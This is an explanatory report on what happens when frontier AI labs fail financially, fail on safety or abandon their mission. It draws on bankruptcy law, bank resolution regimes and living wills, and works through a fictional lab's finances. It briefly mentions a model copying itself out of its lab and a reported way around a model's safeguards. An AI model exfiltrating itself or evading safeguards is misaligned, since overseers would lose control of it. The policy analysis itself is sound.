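# Taking over or winding down companies that develop high-risk technologies

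## What is at stake when a company with dangerous technology fails

Taking over a company means putting someone new in charge of it, with or without a change of owner. Winding it down means ending its operations in a planned way before the company ceases to exist. Both happen all the time under ordinary insolvency law, usually with little at stake beyond jobs and money. But some companies own things that do serious harm when nobody looks after them, such as nuclear plants and oil wells. Others, such as banks and water companies, provide services whose sudden loss would do serious harm. Governments have written special rules for several of these industries, but there appear to be none for frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If a large American lab ran out of money, its case would go to the ordinary bankruptcy courts.

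### How ordinary insolvency works

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts. The federal Bankruptcy Code then offers two main routes, each named after a chapter of the code. In a Chapter 7 case, or liquidation, a trustee takes over the company's assets, sells them and distributes the proceeds to creditors, according to U.S. Courts' official guide, *Process*. In a Chapter 11 case, or reorganisation, the company keeps operating, normally under the same managers, while it works out a plan to repay some of its debts and cancel others. The Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022) explains that Chapter 11 exists because a business may be worth more if it keeps running than if its assets are sold separately.

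When a company files for bankruptcy, an "automatic stay" immediately stops most creditors from suing it or seizing its property. Without the stay, the fastest creditor could take everything and leave nothing for the rest. The law then sets the order in which creditors are paid. Secured creditors, who hold a claim over particular property (the collateral), are paid first from the proceeds of that property. Priority claims come next. Sheppard Mullin, a law firm, lists ten classes of them, with the administrative costs of the bankruptcy second and certain wages fourth. Ordinary unsecured creditors follow, and shareholders come last. A class receives nothing until the class above it is paid in full. If the money runs out partway through a class, its members share what is left in proportion to their claims.

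A fictional company, the example lab, can illustrate the ranking with numbers. It has $9 billion in cash and spends $1.5 billion a month, so its cash will last six months. It owes $10 billion in secured debt and $20 billion in unsecured debt. Its non-cash assets would sell for $12 billion if broken up or $22 billion as a working business, and a sale of the working business would take three months to arrange. It also has one unreleased model, which it considers unsafe to release.

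| | Broken up at once | Sold as a working business after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Cash left | $9bn | $4.5bn |
| Sale proceeds | $12bn | $22bn |
| Total | $21bn | $26.5bn |
| To secured creditors | $10bn | $10bn |
| Left for unsecured creditors | $11bn | $16.5bn |
| Paid per dollar of unsecured debt | 55 cents | 82.5 cents |

These figures assume that the collateral covers the whole secured debt, and they ignore lawyers' fees. Shareholders get nothing either way. The three months of bills, $4.5 billion, are paid before the unsecured creditors because section 503 of the Bankruptcy Code, as published on the US government site govinfo, counts the necessary costs of preserving the estate, including wages earned after filing, as administrative expenses. The unsecured creditors should still accept the delay, since it leaves them $5.5 billion better off. A longer delay would reduce that gain.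 For the first 120 days of Chapter 11, usually only the company can propose a plan, and four months at this rate of spending would cost the example lab $6 billion, two-thirds of its cash.

### Where the process falls short

A Chapter 7 trustee takes control of a business to raise as much money as possible for its creditors, according to a court ruling quoted by the Congressional Research Service. That goal makes sense for a restaurant chain, because few other people have much to lose. It is a poor fit for a company that leaves a hazard behind, runs an essential service, or holds know-how that others could use to cause harm.

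The oldest of these problems is that some hazards last long after a trustee has closed the estate and finished the job. An unplugged oil well, for example, can leak for decades. A corporation gets no discharge in Chapter 7, so its debts legally survive, but it usually then dissolves under state law. Anyone harmed afterwards has a claim against a company with no assets, or has no company to claim against. AI poses a similar problem. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. A copy that gets out before the company closes will still work afterwards.

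When a company that provides an essential service fails, the process takes little account of its users. A hospital that has paid a year in advance for software may be a creditor for the unused months. If the software stops overnight, the hospital could lose many times that amount, but it couldn't claim most of that loss. Whether the service continues depends on whether the company would sell for more as a working business or in separate parts. The example lab is worth more as a working business, so its creditors and users happen to want the same thing. If the parts had been worth more than $17.5 billion, the creditors would have recovered more by closing the lab at once, however many people relied on it.

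Dangerous know-how raises a different problem because, to a trustee, it is an asset. Trade secrets fall within the Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property, as Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) notes. Suppose one bidder would pay $2 billion more for the example lab if the sale included the unreleased model. The unsecured creditors would recover another 10 cents on the dollar, and a trustee who turned the money down would have to explain why. Deleting the model might be safest, but it would destroy property of the estate. Export controls or a security review might stop a particular buyer, but they fall under separate laws that somebody has to invoke in time.

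Such models already exist. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude model Mythos from the general public because it was skilled at finding weaknesses in software. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, only a select group of technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software received it. No court has had to decide what a trustee should do with such a model. Morgan Lewis found virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets, and the best-known recent one, the 2025 collapse of Builder.ai, was mostly about alleged fraud.

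Bankruptcy law does allow some spending to protect the public. A court may confirm a Chapter 11 plan over a creditor's objection only if that creditor receives at least as much as a liquidation would have paid. For the example lab, that floor is 55 cents on the dollar, or $11 billion. Selling the lab as a working business would leave $16.5 billion, so a plan could in principle spend up to $5.5 billion on guarding the dangerous model or helping users move elsewhere and still pass this test. But the test doesn't require this spending, and the money would come from what creditors, who vote on the plan, would otherwise receive.

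### What an AI lab consists of

A failed AI lab would have fewer tangible assets than a failed factory. Its model weights are probably its most valuable asset, and a thief could copy them while leaving the originals in place. The computers often belong to someone else, and the staff can resign. The failure would also affect the lab's users and the agents built on its models. These agents are programs that carry out long tasks for users, such as writing software or making purchases, often with access to the users' own accounts. An agent that loses its model halfway through a task may leave the work in a worse state than if it had never started.

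Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 gives an idea of the sums involved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported for *Fortune* that the company took in $17 billion in the three months to the end of September and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. It was far from insolvent, with $146.6 billion in liquidity, including an available credit line. Its share sale later that month raised a further $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The example lab spends $1.5 billion a month, about a quarter of Anthropic's rate.

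According to the filing, Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though revenue has been growing fast and the payments are spread over years. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months. Chapter 11 lets a company end burdensome contracts and leases, but the suppliers would then have claims for damages, which could far exceed the claims of ordinary lenders.

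A lab's suppliers can also cause trouble. *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, a Reuters report by Shetti and Basil, cites a warning in the same filing that some suppliers depend on outside finance to buy chips. If they lost that finance, computing capacity already under contract could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. A lab might then be unable to serve its customers even while its own accounts still looked healthy.

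Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and Claude wrote more than 90% of that month's contributions to the company's code. An administrator who switched the models off, whether to save money or for safety, would also lose much of the workforce that maintains them. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Smaller customers, roughly 40 million by the research firm Sacra's estimate, together accounted for 26% of revenue. A trustee looking only at income would attend to the large accounts first.

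Even establishing what the lab owns can be hard. Its code and data may be mixed with parts that it licenses from others, and Morgan Lewis notes that some of those licences may not pass to a buyer without the licensor's consent. A buyer could get the weights but not the right to use something they depend on.

### Failing while solvent

Everything so far concerns financial failure, when a company cannot pay its debts. A company can also fail in two other ways while still paying them. It has a safety failure when it loses control of something dangerous, for instance when thieves copy its model weights or a model causes serious harm that the company cannot stop. It has a mission failure when it can no longer do what its founders set it up to do, such as build AI safely.

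Financial failure is easy to recognise because a bill goes unpaid and the creditor has reason to complain. There is no agreed test for safety failure. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Anthropic's solvency had no bearing on the dispute. The Cairo Review treats who was right as almost secondary, since the episode showed that there was no settled way to resolve the disagreement.

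Mission failure is harder still to identify, partly because it can be profitable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that after the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models. A lab that broke such a promise to keep up with a rival might well see its revenue rise, and no creditor would object.

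Some companies are structured to protect their mission from impatient investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, as The Tech Portal reports. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote either group, but this structure offers less protection if the founders or the trust change their minds about the mission.

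One kind of failure can also lead to another. In its fifth month, the example lab would have less than $3 billion left and a finished model it had never sold. Releasing the model might bring in enough money to survive, but it would sacrifice the mission and perhaps safety. The company could make its most dangerous decision before it missed a payment and a bankruptcy court became involved.

### The ladder of control

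Outsiders can take control of a company or end it in several ways, most of which stop well short of seizing it. The mildest is a step-in right, a clause in a contract or licence that lets one party temporarily take over another's operations after a default. An emergency order tells a company what to do or stop doing but leaves its managers in charge. In receivership, an appointed official replaces the managers, as happens to failed banks. Special administration is a court-supervised insolvency procedure that puts keeping an essential service running ahead of repaying creditors. Public ownership, or nationalisation, transfers the company's shares or assets to the state, which some people now discuss for AI labs. Dissolution ends the company's legal existence.

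| Form of control | Who starts it | Who then decides | Who owns the company | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual step-in | The customer, lender or public body that holds the right | That party or its chosen operator, within the contract's limits | The same shareholders | The company resumes control, or the contract ends |
| Emergency order | A government or agency with legal powers | The company's managers, within the order | The same shareholders | The order expires, or the government or a court lifts it |
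| Receivership or special administration | A regulator, minister or creditor, usually through a court | The receiver or administrator | The same shareholders on paper, without control | Rescue, sale, transfer to a new company, or liquidation |
| Public ownership | The government, normally under a statute | Ministers or a board they appoint | The state | Resale, closure, or permanent public ownership |
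| Dissolution | The owners, a court or a public registrar | A liquidator or the directors, until the company ends | Nobody, once the company has gone | The company no longer exists |

A government does not have to try these measures in order, and it cannot use all of them for every kind of failure. Receivership and special administration normally begin with financial trouble, so for a solvent lab that has lost control of a dangerous model, the realistic choices are a step-in right already written into a contract, an emergency order, or public ownership. Dissolution would be the worst response, because it would remove the one organisation with a duty to deal with the model and leave every copy where it was.

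## Deciding when to intervene and who decides

Before anyone can take over a failing company, someone has to decide that it has failed. The law can set a fixed trigger in advance, such as a financial ratio at which a regulator must act, or it can leave the decision to officials' judgement. Bank regulators have tried both, and their most expensive mistakes have come from acting too late.

### The cost of waiting

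American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used deposits to make long-term mortgages, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks. Closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the separate fund that insured thrifts had only $6.3 billion.

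Regulators let most of the insolvent thrifts stay open, a practice known as forbearance. Between 1980 and 1982 they cut the capital thrifts had to hold from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. They also loosened accounting rules so that thrifts selling assets at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and count the part not yet deducted as an asset. Many officials believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear once interest rates fell. But insolvent thrifts had a strong incentive to take risks, since their owners had nothing left to lose and the insurance fund would repay depositors. Many thrifts made riskier loans when new laws allowed it.

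Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the eventual cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. Delay explains only part of the increase from $25 billion, because many thrifts that were solvent in 1983 failed later, some in regional slumps. Before the clean-up was over, the Congressional Budget Office attributed $66 billion of an estimated $127 billion bill, or about half, to the failure to close thrifts as soon as they became insolvent, as reported in American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*.

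Optimism was only part of the reason for the delay. The insurance fund could not afford to close the insolvent thrifts, and the thrifts themselves owned the regional banks that supervised them. Until 1984, the national regulator usually had only five enforcement lawyers, so it avoided cases that a thrift might contest. An AI regulator with no money to run a failed lab, or no staff who understood one, would face similar pressure to wait.

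### Fixed triggers for American banks

In 1991 Congress introduced prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take stronger measures as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets at their book value and paid its debts. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* defines five categories of bank, and regulators set most of the thresholds. The table gives the main ones for national banks, taken from *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Risk-weighting makes safer assets count for less.

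| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A recovery plan and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Forced fundraising, a merger or new managers |
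| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | A receiver, normally within 90 days |

A bank drops a category if it falls short on any one measure. Once it is undercapitalised, it generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to respond. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to a limit of 5% of the bank's assets. If the plan fails or capital falls further, the regulator must take at least one of several listed actions, such as making the bank sell new shares or dismissing its directors. Senior executives cannot receive bonuses without the regulator's approval.

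The last category has the firmest deadline. Within 90 days, the regulator must appoint a receiver or, with the FDIC's agreement, a conservator, either of whom takes control of the bank. The regulator can take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator explains in writing why it would work better. This exception expires after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank's capital is still critically low, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, a receiver must take over unless the heads of both agencies certify that the bank is viable and it meets other conditions, such as having a positive net worth. A bank with $100 billion in assets enters this category with up to $2 billion of equity left, so the receiver should arrive before the equity is gone.

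In practice the receiver often takes over too late. More than 300 banks failed in the financial crisis that began in 2007, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A bank can take bad risks for years before the losses reduce its capital. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that supervisors identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action before both failed in 2023. GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on earlier signs of trouble, such as poor management or too many similar assets, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

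Regulators can already treat a bank as one category worse if it is run unsafely. But they can't use this power to move a bank into the critical category, so bad conduct alone never starts the 90-day period.

### Judgement in European banking

The European test has no numerical threshold. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2014), a bank is "failing or likely to fail" if any of four things is true:

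- It has broken the conditions of its licence badly enough to lose it.
- Its assets are worth less than its liabilities.
- It cannot pay its debts as they fall due.
- It needs exceptional public support, with a few exceptions.

The first three also count if there is objective evidence that they will happen "in the near future", a phrase the regulation does not define. The European Central Bank (ECB) normally makes the assessment for the largest banks. It considers everything it knows as their supervisor, including whether some other action could fix the problem.

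A supervisor may be slow to admit that a bank has failed under its supervision. The regulation therefore lets a second body, the Single Resolution Board, make the assessment itself if it warns the ECB and the ECB does not act within three days. The board also decides whether a private rescue or further supervision could still prevent the failure, and then whether the public interest requires resolution, meaning the use of special public powers to keep the bank's vital functions going while its investors bear losses. If resolution is not required, the bank goes through an ordinary winding-up, as a chart in the Single Resolution Board's *Resolution process* (2026) shows. If it is required, the board adopts a plan, and the European Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object.

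In one respect, this approach would suit an AI lab better than a capital ratio would. Its first condition concerns the bank's licence, so it can cover dangerous conduct at a bank that still has plenty of money. But it works only if the company needs a licence to operate, and American AI labs do not.

### When the example lab would have to change hands

The latest safe date for taking over a lab that is running out of money is easy to calculate. Arranging a sale of the example lab would use up $4.5 billion, so control must pass by the time its cash falls to that amount, three months before the money runs out.

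| Cash when control passes | Best available option | Paid per dollar of unsecured debt |
|---|---|---|
| $9bn | Sell the working business | 82.5 cents |
| $4.5bn | Sell the working business, with no cash to spare | 60 cents |
| $3bn | Break the lab up at once | 25 cents |
| Nothing | Break the lab up at once | 10 cents |

At $3 billion, a lender could still save the sale by lending the missing $1.5 billion. The lab would repay that loan first and still pay unsecured creditors 52.5 cents on the dollar. But nobody could rely on finding a willing lender in time.

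The trigger must also allow time for the decision. If a regulator had 90 days to appoint a receiver, as in American banking, the 90 days would have to start when the lab still had six months of cash, the full $9 billion it has now. If the regulator had to decide within 24 hours, as in Europe, the lab would spend only about $50 million in that time. It makes more sense to define the trigger in months of spending than in dollars, since a lab that doubled its spending would need twice as much cash to get through a sale.

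### What labs have promised

No measure shows that a company is failing its mission the way a cash balance shows that it is running out of money. The closest thing to a trigger is the set of conditions under which labs have said they would stop. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details agreed case by case.

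The trigger is less precise than it sounds, because OpenAI would have decided both whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to success. The promise also did not cover the possibility that OpenAI's own models might become too dangerous. Even so, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited it as one way the company's structure encouraged good outcomes. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise.

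OpenAI has changed the mission by which anyone would judge it. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word "safely" disappeared when the company restructured as a for-profit business. Anthropic's promise to take "as long as is necessary" over new models has no measurable trigger. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a lab was keeping such a promise.

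### Who could hold a lab to its word

A lab's board is best placed to act, because it can see internal test results and dismiss the chief executive. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace a majority of the directors. The board and the trust can act before anything goes wrong, but both are part of the company's own structure, and neither has a deadline for doing so.

State attorneys general have some power over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and they oversee how charities use their assets. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed its October 2025 restructuring on conditions. The nonprofit parent kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of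 a model. The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI broke these terms, and courts can dissolve a company in extreme cases. But the committee, whose members sit on the nonprofit's board, still decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Private groups have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Suing five companies together partly answers the objection that a lab that stops will lose to its rivals. The suit could also discourage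 executives from giving such warnings. A contested case of this size could easily take years, while the example lab has six months of cash.

### Whether a lab should shut itself down

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post from June 2026, argued that one of the leading labs should close and explain that it did not know how to make its technology safe. AI companies often say that stopping would achieve nothing because someone else would build the same thing. The post countered that governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed out of fear of its own product, and that other labs might conclude that a joint slowdown was possible. It presented a shutdown as better than racing ahead with some safety research on the side, but not as a solution to the problem.

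Several commenters doubted that shareholders would let a company close. The author thought that Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation, but was less sure about OpenAI. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could not outvote its founders, but they could still sue.

The objection about rivals is stronger. One commenter imagined that the day after a lab shut itself down, a competitor would cite the shutdown as evidence of how powerful AI had become and invite investors to back its own, supposedly safer, version. Customers would switch to that competitor, and the most cautious lab would lose its influence over the industry. Whether the shutdown helped would then depend on governments acting quickly, which nobody in the discussion could promise.

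Staff could also continue the work at another company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. Another commenter misdescribed this as the board trying to shut the company down and Microsoft starting to hire its employees. But a board that could not enforce that dismissal would probably struggle to close the company against its employees' wishes. Some commenters also expected the government to demand the model weights and chips, so a shutdown could move the technology to a less cautious owner.

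In milder versions of the idea, a lab could stop training more powerful models but keep running the ones it has, or spend its whole budget on safety research until the money ran out. The example lab could not do the second, because it owes more than it is worth and its remaining money effectively belongs to its creditors. Spending all $9 billion on research before a break-up would cut what unsecured creditors receive from 55 cents on the dollar to 10. A lab that wants to be able to stop for safety reasons therefore has to decide while it is still solvent.

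### How much proof to require

The post also asks those who favour a shutdown later rather than now how anyone would know when the time had come. The answer depends partly on who has to prove what. Bank regulators can act on a ratio in a bank's accounts without proving misconduct. A director they dismiss has ten days to ask for reinstatement and must prove that staying would materially help the bank recover.

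Anthropic circulated a draft AI bill in Congress, and Politico published the text in October 2026. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, which would override some state laws. Requiring a court's approval protects companies from officials who are mistaken or hostile. But a danger that takes weeks to contain may become imminent only when it is too late to contain. Similarly, the example lab runs out of cash three months after the last good moment to act.

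A safety trigger therefore has to come early enough to leave time for the response. If independent testers need four weeks to examine a model and secure its weights, a lab could be required to give at least four weeks' notice before a release, and that notice would start the process. The date is easy to check, like a cash balance, but a notice requirement would not help with theft or with a model the lab used only internally. Those cases need other triggers, such as a confirmed copy of the weights outside the company, a refusal to admit inspectors, or a serious security flaw still unrepaired after a deadline. An overdue repair can give earlier warning than a confirmed theft, which comes late, as a fall in capital does.

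How strong the evidence for intervening should be depends on the cost of a false alarm, *F*, and the cost of delay when the danger is real, *D*. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, intervening is better on average when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *D*). Pausing the example lab's work for a month would waste up to $1.5 billion. If delay would cause $100 billion of harm, a pause is worthwhile when the danger is more than about 1.5% likely. Breaking up the lab when it could have been sold whole would destroy $10 billion of value, so a breakup requires a probability of about 9%. Courts in civil cases usually ask whether harm is more likely than not, which in effect treats a false alarm and a delay as equally costly.

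This calculation is weak because the $100 billion figure is invented. Anyone who names a large enough harm can justify almost any intervention, and a government could use the same reasoning against a lab it disliked. Officials who repeatedly raise false alarms will also find it harder to persuade anyone when the danger is real. One safeguard is to let officials order a short pause on modest evidence, but have it expire after, say, 30 days unless they produce more evidence. Taking the company away from its owners should require much stronger evidence because it is far harder to undo.

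## Writing a plan for failure in advance

Whoever takes over a failing company has to learn quickly what it owns, who runs it and which of its services are essential. *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2017) describes how badly this went at Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008. Lehman had more than 7,000 legal entities and more than 900,000 positions in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Its officials estimated that an orderly closure might take six months with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 14 September they learned no support was coming, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early the next morning. The automatic stay, which stops most creditors from acting against a bankrupt company, did not cover derivatives, so most of Lehman's trading partners rushed to end their contracts.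 In one dispute, Lehman claimed a partner owed it $484 million, while the partner claimed Lehman owed $217 million.

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest financial companies to write a resolution plan, or living will, explaining how they could fail without serious harm to the financial system.

### What a bank has to write down

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019) applies mainly to banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets. It requires each company to have a plan for its own failure that would work in an ordinary bankruptcy court. The plan must allow for the company failing during a severe recession and cannot count on a government rescue. The company's board must approve it.

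The company first identifies its critical operations, whose loss would threaten US financial stability, and its core business lines, whose failure would cost the company a lot of revenue, profit or value. Then it works out which subsidiaries and foreign offices each of these depends on. A payments business might belong to one subsidiary, use software owned by a second and rely on staff employed by a third. Closing the third subsidiary would then stop the payments, and a judge who had seen only the company's accounts might not expect that.

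For each part, the company states how much money it would need during a failure and where that money would come from. It describes the staff, buildings and computer systems that its subsidiaries share, and any guarantees they have given each other. It must name the legal owner or licensor of each important system. The plan also needs a strategy in case any of these parts fails or stops, an estimate of how long each step would take, and a list of likely obstacles.

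The plan does not bind a bankruptcy judge or a receiver. In a crisis, it is useful mostly for the information in it and the preparations the company made while writing it.

### How regulators review a plan

The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the FDIC review each plan and normally have 12 months to respond. They can formally reject it only if both conclude that it is not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. Suska points out that Congress never defined "credible". After a rejection, the company usually has 90 days to submit a better plan. If that plan also falls short, the two agencies can demand more capital or restrict the company's growth, and two years later they can order it to sell parts of its business.

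The agencies have not always agreed. In 2014 the FDIC judged the plans of 11 companies not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join in that finding, so the companies faced no penalties. In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs' plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. The first five banks had until October 2016 to fix their plans, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had until July 2017.

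Many of the faults were practical. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, Bank of America had not properly worked out when it would send money to its subsidiaries or file for bankruptcy. Bank of New York Mellon had made too little progress in identifying the services its subsidiaries shared. Suska notes that JPMorgan's forecast of its cash needs after a bankruptcy filing covered only seven days and left out the possibility that foreign governments would freeze its subsidiaries' funds.

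Four of the five banks fixed their plans in time, but Wells Fargo did not. Much of what it wrote about simplifying its legal structure was a few sentences of "aspirational guidance", according to American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted*. The agencies barred it from setting up international bank entities or buying any non-bank company (*Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). Wells Fargo submitted an acceptable plan in March 2017, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April.

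A limit on growth is a sensible penalty because, unlike a large fine, it doesn't weaken a company that may already be fragile. But the Wells Fargo case ended 21 months after the original submission, and regulators have 12 months for their first response. The example lab could run out of money in about six.

### Keeping services running

Operational continuity is regulators' term for a failed company's ability to maintain the services that support its critical functions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found that many of the world's largest banks had made inadequate arrangements for this. According to the board's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024), one common problem is a contract that lets a supplier leave as soon as a bank enters resolution, even if the bank has paid every bill.

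Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects a bank's contracts for critical services to stay in force at the same price as long as the bank keeps paying. If the bank sells a business, the contract should let that business keep using the service for a reasonable period. An AI lab would need such terms most of all from the companies that supply its computing power. A regulator might have no authority over those companies. But the Financial Stability Board thinks suppliers are less likely to leave if they can be reasonably confident of payment, which is a good reason for a lab to keep cash in reserve.

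Staff are harder to keep, since no contract can force them to stay. The board's guidance suggests arrangements for retaining or replacing key people, including those whose part of the business may close. A lab could agree retention payments in advance and train a deputy for every essential job. Money might not be enough if staff are loyal to a chief executive who has just lost the job, as OpenAI's staff were in 2023.

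The people taking over also need records they can understand. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to document each critical service, including its provider, price, contract and equipment, and the other services it depends on. The bank must update these records at least once a year and be able to search them quickly for an outside administrator.

A technology company's customers can prepare as well. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support their critical or important functions. They must test these plans, identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data elsewhere. Their contracts must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. A European bank that relied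 on the example lab's models to detect fraud would probably need such a plan. Plans that look sound individually could still fail if hundreds of customers chose the same rival lab as their fallback, because it might not have enough computing power for all of them.

### Whether planning changes anything

When the US Treasury proposed living wills in 2009, it hoped they would encourage companies to simplify their structures. A bank that had to explain how to take itself apart would notice needless complications, and would have a reason to remove them if regulators could punish it for a bad plan.

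There is some evidence that this happened. By 2016 all eight of the largest US banks had signed an agreement that temporarily stops trading partners from ending derivatives contracts when a bank fails, which addresses one of the main problems at Lehman. Many had changed their contracts with important suppliers so that services would continue if the bank failed. The Federal Reserve and FDIC also reported that many had drawn up proposals to simplify their legal structures, and that some had prepared parts of the business for sale. This is the regulators' own account of a process they ran, and proposals to simplify are much weaker evidence than completed changes would be. The contract changes are more convincing because a judge could enforce them.

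Critics see the plans mainly as paperwork. The full versions reportedly run to tens of thousands of pages, and regulators have had to search them by keyword to get through them. JPMorgan said more than 1,000 employees worked on its plan. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, doubts that writing plans discourages banks from becoming complex, because a bank that has already written several can produce another cheaply. Zhang also notes that regulators set aside Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 plan when the bank failed a few months after filing it.

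Some regulators agree with the critics. Jonathan Gould, who oversees national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, called the process "seriously flawed" in May 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026). He argued that a real failure would probably look quite different from any plan. The agencies had just reviewed plans from the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign banks and found no shortcomings. This may be because the banks have become better at planning, but Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar* also mentions staff shortages at the agencies and a broader move towards deregulation.

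In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting more than half of the required content from a separate set of plans for insured banks. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026) reported that the change would also exempt 16 of the 48 banks that have to file them. FDIC chairman Travis Hill wants less narrative and more of the information officials would need to carry out a resolution. Suska, who defends living wills, concedes that they cannot make the largest banks safe to fail but thinks they have smaller benefits, such as better communication with regulators. On this evidence, an AI regulator should ask for a short plan made up mostly of records and contracts it can check.

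### The gap in AI safety policies

The leading AI labs have published safety policies that set out when they will add safeguards or hold back a model. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) found that these policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and rest on the implicit assumption that prevention will succeed. They include clear triggers for stricter safeguards inside the company but lack triggers and procedures for several kinds of failure. One example is a model that copies itself out of the lab and then fails to improve itself, which would leave everyone unsure how dangerous it was.

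Mengesha blames incentives. A lab that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost itself, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Vague commitments also give managers more room to bargain with regulators.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to possible crises. Labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. An authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. A lab might put up a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised. A lab's insolvency would be a suitable scenario for the registry, since a cloud company's plan to stop supplying a customer that cannot pay could easily conflict with the lab's plan to keep its services running.

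### A plan for the example lab

The example lab's plan could be fairly short. It would need six parts, each of which a regulator could test.

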